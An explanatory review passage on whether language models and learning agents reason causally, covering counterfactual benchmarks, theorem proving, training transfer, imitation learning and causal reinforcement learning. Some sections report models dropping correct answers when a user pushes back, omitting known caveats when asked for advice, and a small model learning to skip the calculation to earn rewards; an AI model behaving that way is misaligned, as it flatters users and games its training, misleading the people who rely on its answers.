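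One result is stronger evidence of pattern matching. The auditors ran a question about overall probability through GPT-5.2 100 times, and it was right every time. When they removed "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. It answered a second question, identical except for the names of the variables, correctly 8 per cent of the time. Neither difference in wording would affect a calculation. However, the model seems to have been answering without its reasoning mode, and turning that mode on raised its score on such questions from 75 to 99 per cent.

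A more direct test would use questions where the shortcut and the calculation give different answers. The hospital item would qualify if it began with the raw survival rates, because comparing them gives "yes" and adjusting for hypertension gives "no".

### Why does everyone score 50 per cent on CounterBench?

Lastly, the auditors argue that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions by Chen and colleagues. Every commercial model tested scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The random forest scored 79.1 per cent.

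CounterBench's questions are logic puzzles with invented names. In one, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog starts a chain that ends in Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox. A hasty reader will say no, since removing a cause usually removes its effects. The correct answer follows only if "A causes B" means that B happens exactly when A does. The text implies this by ruling out unmentioned factors, but doesn't state it.

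After working through practice examples and guidelines, two doctoral students got 97.75 per cent of a sample of 200 questions right, so most of the official answers follow from the rules. Clarke and colleagues gave the commercial models a "one-word prompt", presumably a request for just yes or no.

Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, three models always gave the same answer on four of the five types of question. When the prompt included worked examples and told the model to write out each rule and apply the rules in order, GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8 to 89.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V3's from 51.9 to 91.8. Their earlier scores near 50 per cent therefore did not mean that they couldn't follow the rules.

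The forest cannot have reached its score by working through the rules, because its inputs do not include their order or which event causes which. It can only have found some link between a question's wording and its official answer. Chen and colleagues' material also contains at least one faulty puzzle, an example in their prompt. Under its rules, Pexu causes Kraz and Hwax requires Pexu without Kraz, so Hwax is impossible, yet the text reports that it occurred.

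GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3 per cent on CounterBench but 94 per cent on CLadder's questions about fixed rules, which is still strange. Counting its yes and no answers, and repeating the test with the meaning of "causes" stated, would show whether the prompt caused the low score. Until someone does this, CounterBench is weak evidence that success on CLadder comes from memorised patterns.

### Proving theorems about causal inference

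GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 52 per cent on CounterBench, has also helped to prove new theorems about causal inference. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5.6 Sol and other models to propose results and prove them in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The system starts from a library of 8,179 checked definitions and theorems, including back-door and front-door adjustment.

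Of 144 recorded runs, 14 ended with a result that was sound, new enough by the system's own standard and fully proved. The main one concerns a confounder with many possible values, such as a detailed diagnosis code. With n records and d values, some values will have too few records for a reliable average. Earlier researchers had proved that, in the worst case, no method's mean squared error could be smaller than the order of

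1/n + (d / (n log n))²

but the known methods had not reached this limit. CausalSmith found one that does. It uses ordinary averages for the common values and a polynomial approximation for the rare ones.

This result is about estimation, since the adjustment formula was already known. On identification, bounds and structural causal models, 94 runs produced only one accepted result. Another 34 runs produced sound mathematics, but the system's reviewers did not find the results new enough. Lean verifies the proofs, while language models check that each formal statement matches the accompanying text. Tan and Syrgkanis do not estimate how often this second check fails.

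The system combines several models, a large library and many attempts, so its performance does not show what one model can do in a single answer. But that performance would be hard to explain if these models could only repeat patterns from a public benchmark.

### Working out the causes in a story

Ordinary text doesn't state its causal assumptions the way a theorem or a CLadder question does, so the reader has to work out what causes what. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) tests whether language models can do this, using 2,377 short scenarios from medicine, engineering, history and everyday life. The model has to rewrite each scenario as it would have gone if an event had been different. The rewritten text should change whatever that event affects and nothing else.

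In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked what would have happened if he had listened to music, and in its answer the sky was clear. In another scenario, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy, and in its answer there was no fracture. Both models changed the background facts to fit the new event, as one would if asked what usually accompanies music or physiotherapy.

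GPT-5.4 Pro passed on 55.7 per cent of scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 53.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 52.4, an average of 53.94 per cent. Gemma-27B, a much smaller model, passed on 48.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the responses, and Raghavan and colleagues report high agreement between its grades and those of three human experts.

The grading is strict, because a response fails if it misses any criterion, including the correct use of words like "despite". A model that met each of four independent criteria 86 per cent of the time would pass only 55 per cent of the time. The requests are also deliberately informal and do not tell the model to hold everything else fixed, so the score reflects how a model interprets a casual "what if" as well as whether it can work out the consequences. Raghavan and colleagues tried three phrasings and found little difference, but none stated that rule explicitly.

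Counterfactuals were also difficult for models in two other tests. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. GPT-5 got 93 per cent right when it had to find a cause in the passage, 82 per cent when it had to predict the result of an intervention, and 72 per cent on counterfactuals. The first task is closer to reading comprehension than to Pearl's observational level, so the three tasks do not match the levels of his hierarchy exactly. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) used open-ended questions with long chains of consequences. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but both were far from perfect.

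### Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

Carrying out a causal inference and judging whether the evidence permits one are different skills. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that benchmarks like CLadder test only the first, because they supply the diagram and the numbers. Someone who has the records of models A and B but no diagram has to judge whether the records permit an inference, and the right answer is that the effect is unknown and an experiment would settle it.

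*CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 cases built to test this kind of judgment. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model should reject the claim that the ball improves scores and identify the missing comparison. In 1,360 of the cases, a correlation made a false causal claim tempting. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim in 17.3 per cent of these, GPT-5.2 in 3.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 1.5 per cent.

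A model could have scored zero by rejecting every causal claim, so Geng and colleagues also used a set of 100 cases that included sound evidence, such as randomised trials. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96 per cent of the unsound claims but accepted only 40 per cent of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 rejected all the unsound claims and accepted 90 per cent of the sound ones.

On another 1,000 cases, five older models named the flaw, such as a confounder, 77 to 91 per cent of the time, but in about half of all cases they named it and still reached the wrong conclusion. When a user pushed back, GPT-5.2 abandoned 13 per cent of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75 per cent.

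Chang and Geng studied how to correct such errors. Telling GPT-5.2 only that its answer was wrong fixed 25 per cent of its roughly 50 mistakes, while criticising its causal reasoning fixed 78 per cent. Some of the criticism drew on the benchmark's own notes, so a user without them might correct fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2 was the newest model in either study, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

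Okumura tested more recent models and found that their caution depended on what the user asked for. The study used six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, the time needed to write reports fell by 40 per cent after a firm introduced AI, but the firm had changed its procedures at the same time. One version of each prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other asked for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group.

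| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Each figure is based on 60 responses. The last column comes from a second run, in which the models' initial answers were about as incautious as in the first run. The follow-up was only a request to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" and did not mention confounders.

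The academic prompt asked about causes, so the comparison mainly measures whether a model raises the issue unasked. Most of the cautious advice came from the one scenario where the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or a plan, and only one response in 200 named a specific problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did the scoring, and Okumura's blind scores for 50 of its responses matched its scores 90 per cent of the time.

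The models could evidently recognise these problems, since a single sentence in the prompt was enough to make them mention them. But a manager who doesn't know that a correlation can mislead has no reason to include that sentence.

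## Does training on one kind of causal question carry over to another?

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one level of Pearl's hierarchy and tested them on the others. Training on any level made the larger models better at observational and interventional questions, but no training made them good at counterfactual ones.

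Each question describes a structural causal model with ten variables, each either 0 or 1. It lists each variable's direct causes and gives the probability of the variable's values for every combination of those causes. It then asks how likely one variable is to be 1 after an observation, after an intervention, or, for counterfactuals, after an observation followed by an intervention in the same case. Counterfactual prompts also specify how the background variables produce the outcomes, because the probabilities alone would not determine the answer. An answer counts as correct only if it is within one percentage point of the exact one.

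The prompt contains the whole causal model, so the hierarchy theorem is no obstacle. The levels differ only in the calculations they require. Interventional questions are usually the easiest because they don't require inferring likely causes from an observation.

Lu and colleagues compared two training methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. The researchers applied both methods to versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each time using 8,000 questions from a single level.

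The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after reinforcement learning. It leaves out test questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference to the answer, since a model could answer these correctly without using it.

| Parameters | Tested on | Before training | Trained on observational | Trained on interventional | Trained on counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
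| 7 billion | Observational | 18.6 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| 7 billion | Interventional | 51.0 | 87.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 |
| 7 billion | Counterfactual | 7.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| 32 billion | Observational | 58.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 32 billion | Interventional | 89.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| 32 billion | Counterfactual | 11.0 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

Training on any other level improved answers to interventional questions almost as much as training on interventional questions did. Transfer to observational questions was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, which gained 39 points from training on them but only 21 or 22 from training on another level. The difference was much smaller in the 32-billion-parameter model.

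The models seem to have carried over a better way of adding up probabilities. Before training, they sometimes wrote out one enormous sum over all the relevant variables. Afterwards, they more often removed one or two variables at a time. This method works at every level, and it is also what makes diagrams of low treewidth manageable. The models also made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. Using OpenAI's o4-mini to check the reasoning, Lu and colleagues found errors of this kind in 40 per cent of the 7-billion model's solutions to interventional questions before training and in 16 per cent afterwards.

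The 3-billion-parameter model instead learned to skip the calculation. After training, it answered without any summing in 80 per cent of its solutions to interventional questions, up from 36 per cent. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a procedure that the model already carries out correctly some of the time, and this model's early attempts to calculate rarely succeeded, so they seldom earned a reward.

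### Why counterfactual scores stayed low

Training on counterfactual questions improved counterfactual scores no more than training on the other levels did. The problem was therefore that the models never learned the skill, rather than a failure to transfer it. In the solutions that Lu and colleagues read, no model tried to infer the background variables or build a twin network, and explaining the twin network in the prompt made little difference.

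The training questions may be part of the problem. Of the 8,000 counterfactual test questions, only 712 had an answer that measurably depended on the observation and intervention. If the training questions were similar, a model could have earned most of its rewards while ignoring part of what it was asked. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 73 per cent on the full set of test questions, and that score alone would have made it seem competent.

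The models did much better on 790 counterfactuals with fixed rules, which Lu and colleagues took from CLadder and rewrote in formal notation. The 32-billion-parameter model got 99 per cent of these right before training. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 67 to 85 per cent after reinforcement learning on the harder counterfactuals. The difficulty therefore lies mainly in abduction that involves probabilities.

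### Does the training method matter?

Reinforcement learning usually transferred better than supervised fine-tuning in the two larger models. After training on observational questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got 88 per cent of interventional questions right with reinforcement learning and 61 per cent with fine-tuning. But the comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned model had to answer without showing any working. The 32-billion-parameter model got 89 per cent of interventional questions right when it showed its working and had no extra training, but only 70 per cent when it was fine-tuned and answered without working.

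Lu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, including the working. It then scored 70 per cent on the same transfer, from observational to interventional questions. Both the working and the reinforcement learning seem to have contributed. On the transfer from interventional to observational questions, this fine-tuning scored 42 per cent, slightly above the 40 per cent for reinforcement learning.

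### Programs with a hidden input

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many supposedly counterfactual tests don't require abduction, the step of inferring unstated facts from what was observed. If the question states every relevant fact, the model can just redo the calculation with a new input.

Their own questions use short computer programs with a hidden input. In one, r is a random whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 19 when x was 16. Only r = 3 fits, so the same run with x = 10 would have returned −7. A new run with x = 10 would draw r again and could return any whole number from −8 to −2.

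A program of this kind is a structural causal model with r as a background variable, and running it gives the correct answer to any question about it. Revealing r turns a counterfactual question into an interventional one about the same program, so the difference in accuracy shows how much difficulty abduction (inferring r from the observation) adds. In the training programs, several values of r may fit the observation, and a model must list every possible result to get full marks.

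When r was hidden, the accuracy of strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 25 to 40 per cent. There was a similar gap on word problems. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14 per cent discount and an unstated service fee per tray that the discount does not cover. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. The six trays come to $350.88 after the discount and before the fee, so the fee is 50 cents per tray and the answer is $648.78. GPT-4o got 93 per cent of such problems right when they stated the fee and 69 per cent when they did not. Some drop is expected, since the hidden version requires the same steps plus one more.

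Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen2.5 models on counterfactual questions about programs with simple if-else rules and one hidden input. Their supervised fine-tuning used solutions written by a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the 7-billion-parameter model listed exactly the right answers.

| Test programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
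|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else rules | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden inputs | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning helped on every type of program, though the score on loops remained very low. Without this training, o4-mini scored 74 per cent on loops. Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy on the word problems, even though the training contained only code. Fine-tuning helped with longer programs and slightly with three hidden inputs, but not with loops or word problems.

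The models trained by reinforcement learning appear to have learned to find the hidden value first and then rerun the program. When o4-mini graded the solutions, these models got the highest marks for planning on every type of program, and many of their remaining errors were arithmetic. But the grading scheme was somewhat arbitrary, because solutions that tried every value of r got low marks, even though this is a valid way to do abduction when there are only seven values.

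Written solutions are also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the reasoning short at various points and measuring how much the model's answer changes. Training that rewarded only correct answers did not ensure that the answers depended on the written steps, or that anyone could check those steps.

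### Simulators that grow during training

Vashishtha and colleagues generated their programs from a small number of templates. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) instead had language models write structural causal models as programs, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still ran. This was more reliable than writing the whole program at once. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in turning a clinical scale for stroke severity into a program in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, compared with 20 of 100 when it wrote the program in one go.

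The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on interventional and counterfactual questions about programs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model attempted each question, software checked its answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions. For the same total number of questions, starting with two-variable programs and working up to eight variables gave better results than training only on the smallest or only on the largest programs.

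On new programs with meaningless names, accuracy rose from 15 to 39 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-5.5. On programs about medicine, which were not in the training data, it rose from 18 to 31 per cent, but GPT-5.5 scored 61. These scores are low partly because the model had to predict every variable in the program correctly. But a counterfactual answer counted as correct if it matched any possible outcome.

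The training also improved answers about medical systems described in ordinary language. Here, training on code worked better than training on ordinary-language descriptions of meaningless variables, and training on code and then on descriptions worked best. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5, so the training did not depend on causal knowledge from a stronger model.

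The training mixed interventional and counterfactual questions, so these results show transfer to new subjects and wording but don't show transfer between the two kinds of question. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning can transfer well when a model learns from its own correct solutions, as it did for Lu and colleagues. The fine-tuning that failed on loops and word problems used another model's solutions, which may explain some of the difference, though the tasks differed too.

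### Copying the noise

Language models have already had a great deal of training before such experiments, which makes it hard to tell what they have just learned. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on simulated data. Each sequence contains several pairs of x and y that follow the rule y = βx + noise, with a slope β that varies from sequence to sequence. The network is then given a new x for one of the pairs and has to predict what that pair's y would have been.

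Suppose the other pairs show that the slope is 2, and the chosen pair is x = 1 and y = 2.5. The noise in that case was 0.5, so x = 3 would have given 6.5. A prediction for a new case with x = 3 would be 6, because the noise is zero on average. In general, the counterfactual answer is

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

The network can therefore copy y from the chosen pair and shift it by the slope times the change in x, without explicitly computing the noise. Miller and colleagues prove that a similar shortcut exists whenever the observed values determine the noise exactly, for example when the noise multiplies the outcome instead of adding to it.

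A 12-layer transformer and three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one item at a time, all learned the task. The transformer was the most accurate and needed the fewest pairs. It relied on attention, which lets one position in a sequence use information from another. As expected, transformers without attention did no better than always guessing the average, because their final position had no access to the earlier pairs. Transformers with only attention still learned the task. Attention is not required for counterfactual answers in general, since the recurrent networks pass information along in another way.

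Miller and colleagues also divided eight attention units among one, two, four or eight layers, and found that the error fell as the number of layers grew. A likely reason is that the network has to find the right pair before it can combine it with the slope, and each layer can build on the one before. Accuracy also improved when the training sequences came from a wider variety of rules, including on test sequences whose rules followed a different distribution from those in training.

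They also trained networks on simulated populations of predators and prey that random disturbances push up and down. Each network received the history of one pair of populations and had to predict how they would have changed if they had started at different sizes but undergone the same disturbances. All four types of network learned this about equally well, although the transformer had the highest average error here.

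These networks trained on correct counterfactual answers from a simulator. They learned to estimate the slope of a new sequence, but the assumption that the noise stays the same came from the simulator. If the noise in another process changed sign whenever x was above 2, the correct answer for x = 3 would be 5.5, but the network would still answer 6.5. If positive and negative noise were equally likely, more data would not reveal the mistake, as in the earlier example of noise that changes sign with x.

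## Can a system trained on records of others' actions predict the effects of its own?

When a driver brakes, there is probably something in the road. A system that learns from recordings of drivers can therefore treat braking as evidence of a hazard, even one it cannot see. But if the system later brakes at random, its braking is not evidence of a hazard.

When a driver brakes in a recording, the braking is an observation because it had its usual causes, including whatever the driver saw, whereas the system's own braking is an intervention because it happens without those causes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that anything the expert could see and the imitator cannot becomes a hidden confounder in the recordings. A network may therefore predict an expert's actions and their results as well as possible and still be wrong about the results of its own actions.

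### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is opens the right one 90 per cent of the time. (In the original example the expert never errs, but the argument is the same.) A network trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and finds the prize 90 per cent of the time.

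Now the network has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by choosing at random, and picks the left one. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on the left | left box chosen) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The true probability is still 50 per cent, because a random choice does not depend on where the prize is. If the network had picked the right-hand box, it would have been just as confident about that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

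Later evidence may fail to correct the error. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator starts by pulling arm 3 and mistakes this for the expert's choice. The odds that arm 3 is the best rather than any other given arm then rise sixfold. If the arm pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of three, which still leaves them twice as high as at the start. After pulling arm 3 and losing, the imitator has therefore raised its probability that arm 3 is the best from 20 to 33 per cent, when the correct figure is 8 per cent.

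Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds in which the imitator made this mistake. In two of them it settled on a wrong arm, and in one of those it pulled that arm 19 times and won only 5 times. In three runs without the mistake, the imitator tried more arms at first and later mostly pulled the best one.

The correction is to learn from the results of one's own actions but not from the actions themselves. Write θ for the hidden fact (where the prize is, or which arm is best), a for the action and o for the result. The two ways of updating are

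- if the expert acted: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- if the system acted: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. Omitting it is valid only if θ comes before the action. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, choosing the left box really would mean the prize was there.

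The two updates agree when there is no hidden confounder. For example, if a label on the boxes shows where the prize is, the choice of box adds no information, no matter who makes it. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical settings, because the observations largely reveal what the expert knew.

Even then, an imitator may rely on the wrong part of what it observes. If a car's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, an imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is already on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden confounder of the braking and the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this problem causal confusion. It notes that most work on causal confusion assumes the imitator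 can observe the real cause somewhere in its data, whereas Ortega and colleagues assume it cannot.

### Training with an expert at hand

A network that learns from examples does not apply either formula explicitly, so training has to teach it the right one. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the network predicts what the expert would do and then chooses its own action. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the network gave to that action. The episode then continues from the network's action instead of the expert's. The network's earlier choices provide no information about θ beyond their results, so over many episodes it learns not to treat the choices themselves as evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network trained to the optimum this way makes the same predictions as the second formula.

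This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the network does. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because if the network picks the left box and the recorded expert picked the right one, the recording does not show what happens next. Switching to a recording that starts with the left box does not help, because the prize is on the left in 90 per cent of those recordings. A larger collection would have the same bias. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem that would require assumptions about the hidden confounder.

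Ortega and colleagues argue that language models have the same problem. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers usually know the menu, so in the training text the sentence is good evidence about the menu. A model that doesn't know the menu may generate the same sentence as a guess. If it then treats its own sentence as evidence, as it would someone else's, it will continue as though the guess were correct. They imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers however often the customer says that the menu has tacos. Training a new model on text that an earlier one generated would reinforce such errors.

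How much this affects a particular model depends on its later training. Developers often train language models further on responses the models generate, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this should make causal strategies more reliable than passive training alone.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen and colleagues found a case in which recordings of an expert's actions are enough. The expert does not know the causal structure in advance, so it first intervenes on every variable, then uses the results to achieve a goal. An imitator can learn the first stage easily because it is a fixed routine. After carrying out the routine in a new situation, the imitator has the same information the expert had, and choosing the best action is then an ordinary prediction problem.

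This also explains why self-delusion need not arise. The expert's experiments don't depend on any hidden fact, so P(a | θ) is the same for every θ and the two formulas agree. In the second stage, the expert acts on results that the imitator can also see.

The main test used five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal diagram, with new arrow strengths and noise levels. The agent had five steps to experiment, setting any variable to 4 or −4. It was then told which variable to maximise and earned a reward based on that variable's value. The agent was trained only to imitate recorded expert episodes.

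The training episodes covered 1,277 different diagrams, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. The two could still be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E, and the hardest episodes required the agent to raise E by setting D. An agent that relied on what had been true in training would never have done this. The network's design did not treat the variables as interchangeable, so it could not automatically apply what it had learned about other pairs to D and E.

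The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four simpler strategies. One used the correlation between the goal and each variable separately, and another used these correlations with the other variables held fixed. A third repeated whichever experiment had given the goal its highest value, and the fourth looked for the experiment that had changed the goal most. These strategies often pick the right action, but the agent's choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of the four.

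The agent did much worse when the researchers replaced its experiments with passive observation, in both training and testing, though it still did better than with no information. Its performance on new diagrams also fell when the researchers cut the number of training diagrams to 428, and it was poor with 195. The agent had therefore learned a method for finding causes from many varied examples, but it had to intervene at test time to use it well.

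That method can adapt to the system being tested. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the agent learned to experiment only on those, even when it had never encountered that combination. But the systems were small, had no feedback loops and let the agent set every relevant variable directly, which few real systems allow.

### What explanations add

Some of the tests used objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one particular property. It wasn't told which property, but it could test this by changing objects before its final choice. The recordings included short explanations of the results, for example, that the reward depended on shape. Agents that learned to predict both the explanations and the expert's actions learned the task much better than those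 that learned to predict only the actions.

Explanations also helped where the recordings could not determine the answer. In one version without experiments, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three properties. The researchers then tested the agents on objects that were each unique in only one property. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about another property chose the object unique in that property. The explanations served as a causal assumption, and they would have had the same effect if they had been false, because the training data were consistent with any of the three properties determining the reward.

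Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the experimentation task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example episodes, in which only two of the three properties mattered. Chinchilla could succeed in a new episode where the third property mattered, provided the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It could not have read beforehand which property mattered in the new episode, so it was not reciting in the way the causal parrots argument describes.

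Chinchilla's success depended on what the examples showed. Normally, the expert in the examples tested colour, shape and texture in that order, whatever the results. In another version, the expert stopped as soon as it found the answer, and the answer was never texture, so no example included a test of texture. Chinchilla then did far worse on episodes where texture mattered.

### Combining records with experiments

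Experiments take time and can harm people, so it would be useful to start from existing records. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), records of others' actions are enough to predict the effects of a system's own if those actions depended only on recorded information and independent chance, or if a causal diagram makes the effects identifiable. A system that chooses its own actions by a known rule, using only information it records, automatically meets the first condition. It can therefore use the results to evaluate other rules too, as long as it has tried the relevant actions.

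Their example is a clinic with two treatments. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, but the records leave out age. The youngest 40 per cent of patients would recover with treatment 0, but only the youngest 30 per cent would recover with treatment 1.

| | Recovery in the records | Recovery if everyone gets it | Bounds from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
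| Treatment 0 | 0% | 40% | 0 to 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 37.5% | 30% | 30 to 50% |

In the records, treatment 0 never works, because only patients too old to recover receive it. A learner that can experiment will eventually find that treatment 0 is better, but it has to decide how long to experiment. It may choose the wrong treatment if the trial is too short, and a long trial gives many patients the worse treatment. In simulations with 5,000 patients, Bareinboim and colleagues tried random trials of 100 to 900 patients before committing to one treatment, and 500 gave the best overall result.

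They also tested a learner that always chose the treatment whose recovery rate could plausibly be highest given the results so far. Without prior data, it soon identified treatment 0 as the better one. When the researchers first gave it 5,000 of the clinic's records and had it treat them as results of its own experiments, it favoured treatment 1 and did not fully correct this bias until the end of 10,000 rounds. About 1,000 of those records would be of patients who received treatment 0 and did not recover. If 400 of the next 1,000 patients given treatment 0 recovered, its combined recovery rate would still be only 20 per cent. Xun's small networks made a similar error when they received both kinds of evidence.

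Confounded records can still help if the learner uses them only to set bounds on the effects of actions. Suppose that 80 per cent of the patients in some records received a treatment and only a tenth of these recovered. Even if the treatment would have cured all the other patients, its overall recovery rate could not exceed 28 per cent. Once experiments show that another treatment has a higher recovery rate than this, the learner can rule out the first without trying it on anyone. In the clinic, though, the upper bounds are too high to rule out either treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues report a proof that a learner using such bounds does at least as well as one that starts without any data.

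### When an intention is evidence

Random experiments remove the hidden confounder's influence on the action, but they also lose the information that the original choice would have revealed. In the hospital example, 44 per cent of patients survive under the doctors' own prescriptions. If a system that cannot see hypertension replaced the doctors and prescribed the drug at random to the same share of patients, 29 per cent, survival would fall to 36 per cent. If the system learned from a trial to stop prescribing the drug, 40 per cent would survive, still fewer than under the doctors.

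The system could match the doctors if it knew what each doctor intended to prescribe, because the drug raises survival among the patients they would give it to and lowers survival among the others. A doctor's intention carries information about hypertension, and therefore about resistance.

Bareinboim and colleagues apply this idea to an agent's own intentions. Before acting, the agent notes what it is inclined to do and asks what would happen if it did something else. In the casino example from earlier, an agent would win more often by playing the machine that comes after the one it was inclined to choose. To learn this, it has to record its intention each time, pick a machine at random, and compare the machines' payouts separately for each intention.

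This is consistent with the correction for self-delusion. The intention is an observation, because it still has its usual causes, while the action the system takes is an intervention. Whether the intention is informative depends on those causes. If a random number generator picks a box, its output carries no information about the prize. The system can do better by taking its intention into account if an unrecorded input affects both the intention and the outcome, or if an opponent can predict the intention and prepare for it.

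## Does acting well show that a system has a causal model?

It does if the system acts well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer could reconstruct a causal model of the environment from such a system's choices. The model is exact if the choices are the best possible and approximate if they are slightly worse.

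People often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as showing that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem proved only that at least one of the best possible controllers always responds the same way to the same state of the system. That controller could give the same response to every state.

They measure performance by regret, which is the average payoff of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable in the environment to a fixed value or transforms its usual value, for example by adding 1, without regard to the other variables. Shifts can also be random mixtures of these interventions. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects, and the doctor has to make good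 decisions there without trial and error.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Its regret is low for every shift of every relevant variable, including any hidden common causes.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The agent's choice affects its payoff but not the other variables that determine the payoff.
- The observer knows what the variables are and how the payoff depends on them.

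The observer can then recover the causal diagram and the probabilities for all variables that influence the payoff, directly or indirectly, except in a set of cases with measure zero. In one such case, a variable changes the payoff's spread but not its average, so it never affects the best choice.

### Reading probabilities from bets

Suppose an agent in model A or B bets on Y without seeing X or Y. A correct bet on 1 earns two points, a correct bet on 0 earns one, and a wrong bet earns nothing. The agent should therefore bet on 1 whenever the probability that Y is 1 is above one third.

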